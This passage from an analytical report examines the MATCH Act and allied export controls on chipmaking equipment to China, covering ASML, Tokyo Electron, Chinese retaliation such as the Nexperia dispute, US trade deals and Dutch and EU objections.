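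Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on China, which provided 34.1 per cent of its revenue in the year to March 2026. The original bill would also have banned sales to China of cryogenic etching machines, which the company makes. TrendForce reports that a revised version dropped that ban, leaving the company's sales to particular customers such as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC most at risk.

The companies could also lose the Chinese market to local competitors, with or without new controls. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. Long before the American restrictions, a 2015 roadmap under the Chinese government's "Made in China 2025" programme called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund has raised an estimated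 $100 billion over three rounds.

China missed the first of the two lithography targets. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, it still had no commercially viable DUV machine in late 2025, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype. Optics are a particular obstacle because Chinese firms have nothing comparable to the lenses and mirrors that ASML buys from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT.

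ASML's executives play down Chinese competition when discussing the company's prospects but warn about it when discussing the MATCH Act. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, has said that Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress and lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). That same week, Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two statements are compatible if a ban would give Chinese lithography makers the motivation they lack, but both also suit a company that wants to reassure investors and keep selling to China.

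John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, draws the opposite conclusion from the same threat. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market. His committee adds that partial controls help Chinese toolmakers, who can replace foreign machines one type at a time and have their products tested in fabs full of foreign equipment. A comprehensive ban would make them develop every type at once, with fewer working fabs to learn from.

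Chinese toolmakers already have plenty of state money, so the dispute is largely about whether a ban would bring them more customers. A ban would push fabs that now buy proven foreign machines towards Chinese ones. The committee's reply holds only if the ban also leaves Chinese toolmakers with fewer fabs to supply. That would take years, since the fabs could keep using the foreign machines they already have.

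The answer probably varies by type of machine. In etching, where Chinese firms already have a foothold, a ban could quickly bring them new customers. In lithography, they first need a machine that works reliably, and having more customers would not be enough to solve the problem of optics. Backfill and Chinese competition are both easiest where several firms can already make the machine, so the companies that gain most from backfill are also the most exposed to Chinese rivals.

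### Lost revenue and research

Toolmakers pay for research largely out of their sales, so losing sales to China could weaken the technological lead that the controls are meant to protect. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or 14.4 per cent of its sales. If it lost €9 billion of Chinese revenue and kept that ratio, it would spend about €1.3 billion a year less on research.

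But demand for AI chips has already more than filled a gap of that size. ASML expects its total sales to rise by more than €11 billion in 2026. Without its expected Chinese revenue, it would still sell at least €35 billion, more than its worldwide sales in 2025. The company now expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

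Supply is tight for immersion scanners as well. ASML can make about 130 of them in 2026 and plans to raise that number by 30 per cent in 2027. As long as customers outside China are waiting, ASML can sell them many of the machines that a new control would keep out of China. Allied firms with full order books may be slower to take orders that American firms have lost, which would reduce backfill without any change in the law. Machines for older chips might be harder to redirect, since demand for them outside China was still weak in 2025.

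ASML's 2025 accounts also cast doubt on the idea that research spending rises and falls with Chinese revenue. Its machine sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion that year, but its research spending rose by 9.2 per cent. The company returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, nearly twice its research budget, so it could absorb a large loss by paying out less.

Even before the AI boom, the industry's leaders were relaxed about losing sales in China. In November 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out of any growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Rick Wallace of KLA had made a similar argument the month before. They were probably too optimistic, because the Chinese government subsidises fabs to become self-sufficient, and other countries would not necessarily build fabs to replace them.

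The research argument is stronger over a full business cycle. When customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, toolmakers made up for it by shipping more to China. If AI investment slumps after the allies have closed that market, toolmakers will have to cover the shortfall some other way. Losing China would take a larger share of Tokyo Electron's revenue than of ASML's.

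## Chinese retaliation against allied states

An allied government that restricts its toolmakers also has to consider how China might retaliate. China produces nearly all the world's gallium and refines most of its rare earths, so it can hurt industries unrelated to chipmaking equipment.

Retaliation is a measure a government takes to punish another government's act or to make it reverse that act. Ordinary trade policy has its own aim, such as building up an industry, and would make sense even if the other government had done nothing. In December 2025, for example, China introduced a rule that chip plants should buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to Benson and Linafelter of CSIS. The rule could reduce sales at ASML and Tokyo Electron, but China was trying to build its own toolmakers long before the allied controls.

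### Four tests, case by case

Four factors help to identify whether a Chinese measure is retaliation: how soon it followed the other government's act, what reason China gave, whether it singled out the country or company involved, and whether China designed it to be easy to lift in exchange for a concession. No single factor is conclusive, because officials can prepare a measure for months and then choose a convenient day to announce it.

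| Chinese measure | Timing | Stated reason | Target | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Micron chips in critical infrastructure, May 2023 | Seven months after the US rules of October 2022 | Cybersecurity | One American company | No end date |
| Gallium and germanium licences, July 2023 | Three days after the Dutch equipment order | National security | All countries | Officials can grant or withhold each licence |
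| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Two days after new US tariffs | National security | All countries | Officials can grant or withhold each licence |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Ten days after the US affiliates rule | National security | All countries | Suspended within a month |
| Export stop at Nexperia, October 2025 | Four days after the Dutch order | Dutch interference | One company | Eased within a month |
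| Ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military, January 2026 | Two months after a Japanese statement on Taiwan | That statement | Japan | No end date |

China's gallium and germanium controls were probably retaliation. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, denied that they targeted any country, but both metals are used in chips, and a former vice-minister of commerce publicly called the controls the beginning of China's countermeasures. In December 2024, one day after BIS issued its new equipment rules, China banned exports of the metals to the United States. It later suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, WorldECR reported.

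China opened its review of Micron on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its equipment controls. Micron was a convenient target because Samsung and SK Hynix could supply similar chips. These allied firms could therefore backfill American sales that China, rather than Washington, had blocked. Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage them from doing so. South Korean officials said the companies would decide for themselves, although both needed American permission to keep equipping their Chinese plants.

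China imposed its 2025 rare-earth controls mainly in response to Washington, but they also hurt allied companies. Suzuki had to stop making its Swift car for a time after the April controls. ABC17 News linked the October expansion to Chinese anger at the affiliates rule, which extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. The October rules would have required licences for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, much like an American de minimis rule. They also provided for case-by-case review of rare earths used to make advanced chips.

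China's recent measures against Japan mostly concern Taiwan. In November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is a legal condition for using its armed forces. China retaliated by warning its citizens against travelling to Japan, halting seafood imports and, in January 2026, restricting dual-use exports to Japan. Japan could not have ended these measures by repealing its chip controls.

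In January 2026, MOFCOM also opened an anti-dumping case against Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit films on wafers. It said a Chinese producer had complained about low prices. The complaint may have had merit, but officials may also have welcomed the chance to pressure Japan.

### Nexperia

China's halt to Nexperia's exports is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes more than 110 billion diodes, transistors and other simple components a year. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). About 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a chip packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite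 Control Dispute*, 2026).

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply.

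The government's stated concern was Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), it accused him of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Nexperia had brought a case before the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang and put nearly all the voting rights under an independent administrator, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025).

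American pressure also played a part. In June 2025, US officials discussed a possible exemption for Nexperia with the Dutch foreign ministry. "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced," according to the minutes quoted in *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025). *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang had resisted changes that might have protected the company from the American restrictions.

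The affiliates rule best explains the timing of the minister's action, while Zhang's alleged transfers gave him a legal reason to act. The two may be connected, since the Enterprise Chamber found indications in February 2026 that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". But the court reached its decision independently of the minister's order, according to Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

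On 4 October MOFCOM banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components, blaming the Dutch government's "improper interference in Nexperia's internal corporate affairs". On 26 October Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit. China said this had worsened the shortage. Nexperia (2026) blamed its Chinese managers, accusing them of refusing to pay other parts of the company and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

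European carmakers warned on 29 October that they might have to halt production within days, according to Transport Topics (2025). Honda cut production in Canada and shut plants in Mexico. It put the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). The dispute between China and the Netherlands thus cost Honda, a Japanese company, more than many controls on chipmaking equipment have cost the toolmakers.

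The shortage eased after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. China announced exemptions for civilian exports on 1 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after two days of talks in Beijing. He called the suspension a response to Chinese goodwill. He also said the company no longer showed signs of the conduct that had prompted the order, according to Dutch News' *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after "constructive talks"* (2025). MOFCOM welcomed the suspension as a first step but demanded that he withdraw the order completely.

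The court's measures stayed in force, so the headline of Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* went too far. Supplies did not fully recover because the Dongguan plant was still short of wafers. The plant turned to Chinese suppliers, and by August 2026 Nexperia China said that nearly all its chip production was local. It also claimed to have delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

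Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan in damages and its control of Nexperia restored, while Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with penalties that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million. It also allowed the court-appointed officials to look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, these officials had proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese units and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny planning to divide the company.

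Nexperia is already divided in practice. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The Dutch government intervened to keep Nexperia's production available to Europe. Europe has kept the wafer plants but lost dependable access to the Dongguan site.

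### China's legal tools

For years China relied heavily on informal pressure, such as unexplained customs delays. Since 2020 it has built up laws that resemble American and European ones.

| Legal tool | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | Stop operators of critical infrastructure from buying a product | Micron, 2023 |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Require licences, bar named buyers and respond in kind to other countries' controls | Gallium and germanium, 2023 |
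| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Restrict a foreign company's trade and investment in China | TechInsights, the Canadian research firm, 2025 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Sanction foreigners, and let Chinese companies sue those who carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" | Wingtech's lawsuit, 2026 |
| Technology export catalogue | Ban or license transfers of know-how | Draft additions, October 2026 |

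Wingtech's lawsuit accuses Nexperia and others of enforcing discriminatory measures imposed by the Dutch side, according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026). That accusation uses the wording of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In August 2026 the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit. A company with factories in China has more reason to fear such a lawsuit than a lawsuit under the EU's blocking statute.

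In April 2026 China issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. Benson and Linafelter describe them as combining export controls, anti-sanctions provisions and other scattered powers into one framework. They expect Beijing to use these powers faster if Congress passes the MATCH Act. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MOFCOM warned that month it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law.

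### The draft rule on memory technology

A newer Chinese proposal could affect Samsung and SK Hynix. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix* (Downing, 2026) reported on 7 December that companies would need a licence to export the technology for bonding wafers in 3D NAND. Manufacturers using this method make the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then join the two. YMTC was an early user, and both Korean companies have reportedly licensed its patents. *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes industry concern that the rule could disrupt those agreements and the companies' plans for new NAND chips. The rule would also cover DRAM but would not restrict finished chips.

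China published the proposal on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would restrict the design of both 3D flash memory and AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters already have to register transfers in advance, as China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) explains.

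The revision looks more like ordinary technology policy than retaliation. No South Korean measure preceded it, the memory item is a small part of a long list, and MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. The gallium case is a reason for some scepticism about that denial, but a simpler explanation is that China now leads in some technologies and wants to protect them, much as South Korea and Japan do with their own laws on sensitive know-how.

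Officials could still use the rule to retaliate later, for example by delaying a licence for Samsung during a dispute with Seoul. The draft also leaves unclear whether the rule covers patent licences. It exempts technology already in the public domain, and patents are public documents, but Chinese law generally treats licensing a patent to a foreigner as a technology export.

### Did the threats work?

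Chinese threats have not made the Netherlands repeal its equipment controls. China's ambassador warned of consequences in March 2023, but the Dutch government still issued its export control order that June and widened it in 2024 and 2025. The best evidence of a concession is that Economy Minister Vincent Karremans suspended his order on Nexperia seven weeks after issuing it. But he did so after China had begun to allow chip exports again, and the EU added ASML's newer immersion scanners to its common control list in the same week.

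The Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act suits China, but the Netherlands has its own reasons for it. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a declaration the day before the Dutch trade minister criticised the bill in parliament in November 2026. The declaration reaffirmed the importance of their dialogue on export controls but did not commit the Netherlands to relaxing any controls.

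Japan has also continued to add controls. In September 2024 the press reported that Chinese officials had threatened to cut off Japan's supply of critical minerals if it restricted exports of more chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota was worried. Japan added items to its controls that month and again in May 2025. It had some protection because it had been stockpiling rare earths and finding other suppliers since 2010, when China held up shipments during a territorial dispute.

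South Korea has been the most cautious, and it has recent experience of Chinese retaliation. In 2016 it agreed to host an American missile-defence system called THAAD. China said the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. Citing fire safety, Chinese authorities closed most of the stores in China run by Lotte, the Korean company that provided the land for THAAD. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. China never formally acknowledged a boycott, and it kept buying the Korean memory chips that its electronics factories needed.

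China's boycott did not get THAAD removed. But in October 2017 Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile-defence network and would not turn its cooperation with Washington and Tokyo into a military alliance. After this experience, Korean officials insisted that Chip 4 was only a forum for consultation.

These cases probably understate the effect of threats, because governments can abandon a control in private without the public learning of it. If allied officials considered ten controls and dropped six for fear of Chinese retaliation, the public would see only the four that went ahead and might conclude that threats never work. Threats can also narrow a control without stopping it. The Dutch and Japanese governments kept their 2023 understanding with Washington secret and avoided naming China in their rules, which suggests that they took the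 risk of retaliation seriously.

Not every missing control can be attributed to China. No new Japanese control took effect between February and early November 2026, which could reflect Chinese pressure or the usual pace of rule-making. South Korea has not matched the American equipment controls, but it might have made the same choice without any threat from Beijing because its companies have plants in China to protect.

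## Tariffs, trade truces and the MATCH Act

The United States, like China, has put economic pressure on American allies. In July 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs of 30 per cent on goods from the European Union and 25 per cent on goods from Japan and South Korea. The tariffs gave Washington new leverage in negotiations, and the MATCH Act would let it stop negotiating after a fixed number of days.

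### Persuasion, exchange and compulsion

A government persuades an ally by changing how the ally sees its own interests, for instance by sharing intelligence about what a Chinese customer does with ASML's machines. In an exchange, it offers something the ally wants in return for a control the ally would not otherwise adopt. It compels an ally by making refusal ineffective or very harmful to the ally, as when BIS claims authority over a Dutch machine that the Dutch government would have allowed ASML to ship.

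Exchange and compulsion can be hard to tell apart, because a threat can create the benefit being offered. If Washington imposes a tariff and then offers to lower it, the ally makes concessions to regain part of what it had before. The 2025 trade talks followed this pattern.

How an ally is brought to adopt a control affects how well the control works. A government that believes in it has reason to look for evasion and refuse doubtful licences. A government that adopted it under pressure can leave it in force but approve most licence applications, and outsiders would struggle to notice because allied governments rarely discuss individual licences.

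### What the 2025 trade deals say about export controls

The United States reached outline deals with Japan, the EU and South Korea within nine days in late July 2025 and published fuller terms between August and November.

| Ally | US tariff on most goods | Main promises to the United States | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15% | $750 billion of energy purchases, $600 billion of investment | General cooperation, plus security rules for American AI chips |
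| Japan | 15% | $550 billion of investment | No commitment to match US equipment controls |
| South Korea | 15% | $350 billion of investment | No commitment to match US equipment controls |

The EU's joint statement with Washington, issued on 21 August 2025, lists export controls among several subjects for cooperation, alongside investment screening and duty evasion. It is more specific about AI chips. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth from the United States and to work towards American-style security requirements, so that the technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". This passage covers European imports of American chips and does not address exports of Dutch chipmaking machines.

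South Korea's November 2025 fact sheet is more precise about chip tariffs than about chip controls. In it, Washington promised that the terms of any future tariff on Korean chips would be no worse than those it gave a competitor with a similar volume of trade, which in practice means Taiwan.

Malaysia accepted much stronger language in its October 2025 trade agreement, undertaking to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from backfilling. American negotiators did not obtain such a clause from the governments whose companies make the most important machines. Perhaps they preferred to use their leverage to secure investment and energy sales, or perhaps the larger allies refused.

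A private promise is possible, since the 2023 understanding was secret, but the timing of the EU's next controls does not suggest one. Although the Commission adopted them less than three weeks after the joint statement, the member states had endorsed them in May, before the July deal.

The tariff threat has since weakened. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise them. Tariffs imposed under other laws, including those on cars, stayed in place.

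### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

Washington was also negotiating with Beijing, and offered one of its own controls as a concession. The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies held a combined stake of 50 per cent or more. If one listed firm held 30 per cent of a toolmaker and another held 25 per cent, the rule covered the toolmaker even if it was not listed itself. BIS meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries.

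The rule burdened allied firms, which had to trace their customers' ownership and sometimes, as in Nexperia's case, their own. It also helped push the Dutch government into an emergency intervention the day after the rule appeared. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China suspended its wider rare-earth rules.

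BIS said the rule would close a security loophole, but Washington shelved it six weeks later, while the Netherlands was still dealing with the consequences at Nexperia. Allied officials could fairly conclude that the United States would negotiate over its controls when China had something to offer. The suspension order set the rule to return on 10 November 2026. Unless BIS extended the suspension, exporters have had to check for listed owners again since that date.

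### American AI chips for China

The United States has also loosened its controls on AI chips while asking allies to tighten theirs on chipmaking machines. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier limits, and in December it announced that it would allow the much more powerful H200. The government was to take a share of the revenue from both.

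Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still allows H200 exports to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

According to 虎嗅网, Dutch ministers object to the MATCH Act on the grounds that Washington wants to restrict its allies' trade while American companies keep exporting high-performance AI chips. American officials can answer that a chip is a single product, whereas a lithography machine makes chips for decades. This difference justifies treating the machines more strictly.

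The administration's main defence of selling chips to China undermines its case for restricting sales of chipmaking machines. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that selling China somewhat older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. ASML makes much the same argument for selling older scanners. Washington needs to explain why this reasoning justifies selling Nvidia's H200 chip but not ASML's NXT:1980i scanner.

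### BIS's warning and its loss of negotiators

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler warned Congress that the United States might act alone against backfill, which was a step from persuading allies towards compelling them. At the time, BIS was losing the experienced negotiators it needed for both approaches.

The bureau's ordinary work has suffered too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

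A shortage of negotiators makes a statutory deadline more attractive to impatient members of Congress, but also harder to meet. Under the MATCH Act, BIS and the State Department would have to review the world's chipmaking equipment, negotiate with every country that makes the critical types, and judge whether each ally's rules had the same effect as American ones. If the talks failed, BIS would have to license the trade of companies it had never supervised directly.

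### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with ten colleagues on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and approved the bill on 22 April.

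| | Bill as introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of machines and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on sales of critical machines to China | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in the most sensitive plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
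| De minimis threshold | Zero | Zero |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The substitute first requires officials to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China cannot produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They must also identify key plants, including Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, all plants of Chinese toolmakers, and restricted plants of the companies named in a 2022 defence law (SMIC, YMTC and CXMT).

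The bill as introduced explicitly named immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, whatever their performance. The substitute relies instead on entries in the American control list. Under the substitute, officials must ignore one technical condition in an entry on lithography machines, apparently the overlay limit, so immersion scanners still seem to be covered as a class. The substitute no longer explicitly mentions cryogenic etching.

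Talks with allies would begin on the day the MATCH Act became law. The United States would ask them to adopt a presumption of denial for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, and for nearly anything going to a key plant, including unlisted goods. Allies would not have to copy American wording and could use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". Within 120 days, officials would have to report to Congress on any incentives that might help, but the bill provides none.

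After 240 days, the agencies would either certify that all the supplier countries had complied or list those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps and the delay served American security. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the deadline would fall on 29 August, or as late as 28 October with the extension. Under the bill as introduced, the deadline would be 31 May.

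The Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to exports by companies from countries on the non-compliant list. It could remove exemptions, such as the Dutch and Japanese exemptions from the equipment rule, and restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components. Covered items include any foreign product with controlled American content, however little, and any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology.

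Foreign toolmakers would be prohibited from selling to key plants, a stricter rule than the presumption of denial that a cooperating ally would itself apply. BIS would also write to the toolmakers' chief executives to explain the rules and penalties.

The substitute version of the MATCH Act requires a licence for servicing in key plants, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. It drops the introduced bill's policy of denial, but a later clause says officials must review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or it could mean only that all allies should apply one standard. ASML's service business in China could depend on which reading BIS adopts.

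Both texts of the MATCH Act exempt exports to existing plants in China owned by companies headquartered elsewhere, as long as those companies keep operating them. This would spare Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants from the new countrywide controls. The plants would still need the annual licences that BIS already requires, and the exemption would not cover a plant built after the bill became law.

Under the bill, Washington could lift its controls on an ally's exports if the ally later complied. It would have 60 days to restore them after finding that the ally had "materially weakened" its own controls, including through licensing practices. That clause would affect the Netherlands most because Dutch officials now have wide discretion over licenses for the 1970i and 1980i. If they approved many exports, Washington could reimpose its controls even if the Dutch rules had not changed.

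### Where the 150 days come from

Many press reports still describe the bill as it was introduced. For example, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported in late November that allies would have 150 days, although the committee had approved 240 days seven months earlier.

Some of these reports may reflect a newer text. Faisal describes a version negotiated for the annual defence bill that would give allies 150 days and require American permission to service restricted tools, instead of banning servicing outright. This pairs the introduced bill's deadline with servicing terms like those of the substitute. Either negotiators or reporters may have combined the two. The two bills' deadlines differ by three months, which is enough time for a Dutch minister to issue an order but not for a parliament to pass a contested law.

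### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that American toolmakers gave up sales in 2022 that Dutch and Japanese competitors were free to take. The substitute's stated aim is to "ensure a level global playing field" as well as to protect security. The sponsors can also point to slow diplomacy, which gave Chinese fabs almost two years to buy the 1980i before the Netherlands controlled it.

A deadline might strengthen the American negotiating position even if Congress would prefer never to enforce it. The State Department could tell the Dutch government that it did not control the decision, and the Dutch government could tell Beijing the same about new Dutch controls.

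The fairness argument is sound for etching and deposition but not for immersion lithography, where ASML has no American rival. The sponsors need to justify controls on immersion scanners by arguing that the machines let China make advanced chips, whether or not American firms have lost orders.

The bill has bipartisan support. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs it along with two bills on AI chips. "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips," she said, as quoted by Faisal. One of the chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This partly answers the Dutch complaint about double standards, because the bill's supporters in Congress want to tighten controls on both chips and equipment, even though the administration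 loosened those on chips.

### Objections from the allies and the industry

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's claim of jurisdiction. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill unilateral, extraterritorial and very unwise, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰首相公开反对美国MATCH法案！限制出口DUV光刻机会加速中国技术突破* (2026).

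Opposition in parliament is unusually broad. 蕃新聞's *美擬立法限售晶片設備給中國* (2026) reports that one member called the bill a disaster for ASML and the Dutch economy, while another said Washington seemed unable to tolerate a leading company like ASML in Europe. During a debate on 26 November, a member asked whether the Americans wanted to move ASML to the United States. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, replied that America was not in charge in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, according to 凤凰网.

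The sponsors reply that the bill leaves licensing with any ally that matches American policy. The ally would still issue the licenses, but it would have to reach the decisions Washington wanted. A Dutch minister, for example, could approve sales only as often as an American official would, and would therefore lose most of the discretion over them.

Japan's stated policy of allowing exports whenever possible conflicts at least as much with the bill, which calls for a presumption of denial for exports to China. Japan could keep the country-neutral wording of its rules and refuse more licences, but the Chinese government would soon notice the change.

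Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, shares the Dutch objection, but the Commission could not satisfy the bill for Europe because member states control export licensing. To meet the deadline for "all" supplier countries, Washington would need several European governments to cooperate, probably including Germany, whose companies supply lenses and lasers for ASML's machines.

Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of CSIS raise a legal objection that is weak for lists of machines but much stronger for the bill's demand about key plants. Dutch law has no general way to stop an unlisted item, such as a pump, from going to a particular commercial fab. The escape clause on "practical effect" would not help, because exporters do not need a licence for unlisted goods and officials would have no application to refuse. The Netherlands would have to list many ordinary goods for every destination or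 pass a new law, and neither would be easy within 240 days.

The committee substitute partly accounts for ASML's warning that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking. Officials would review every year whether China can already make a comparable machine. If it can, they could stop treating the machine as a chokepoint, unless it is on the bill's fixed minimum list, which seems to include immersion scanners.

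The deadline could also cause stockpiling. The bill requires officials to explain how they would prevent this, but only if they extend the deadline. A shorter period would reduce stockpiling but leave allies less time to act. The introduced bill and the substitute both face this tradeoff, though they balance it differently.

A commentary on 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, points out that the United States has offered the Netherlands no compensation or alternative market. It also says that a European supplier of coating materials for ASML was among the 14 organisations that China cut off from dual-use exports in July 2026, and that the company might have closed within months without Chinese minerals. The EU was negotiating with Beijing over the materials in ASML's machines while Congress was debating who could buy the machines.

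### What The Hague could do in return

So far the Dutch government has relied on lobbying. It raised the bill during the king and queen's visit to the United States in April 2026 and rejected it in writing in May. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The cabinet is now working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. 虎嗅网 reports that the cabinet would ask the administration not to enforce the law if it passed. Jetten also planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

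Asking for non-enforcement might work because, although the deadline would be binding, the administration would decide whether an ally's policy had the "same practical effect" as its own. A president who wanted a trade deal could judge the evidence generously. Congress anticipated this by demanding detailed reports, but it would have few ways to overturn a certification.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would be a much stronger response. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description unusually well because it sets out what allies must adopt and the consequences if they do not. Washington would argue that it was protecting its own technology and security.

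The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion, which takes at least 15 of the 27, with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through talks.
4. If the talks fail, it can propose tariffs, limits on American companies' access to public contracts, or restrictions on services, investment and exports.

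A threat is enough to start the process, so the EU would not have to wait for the deadline. If it began when the bill became law, it could probably reach a formal finding of coercion within the 240 days. The votes are less certain. The public total is six of the 15 needed, counting the Netherlands and the five member states that backed it on 30 November. Others may join, but governments with large exports to the United States would risk new tariffs to protect the sales of a Dutch company.

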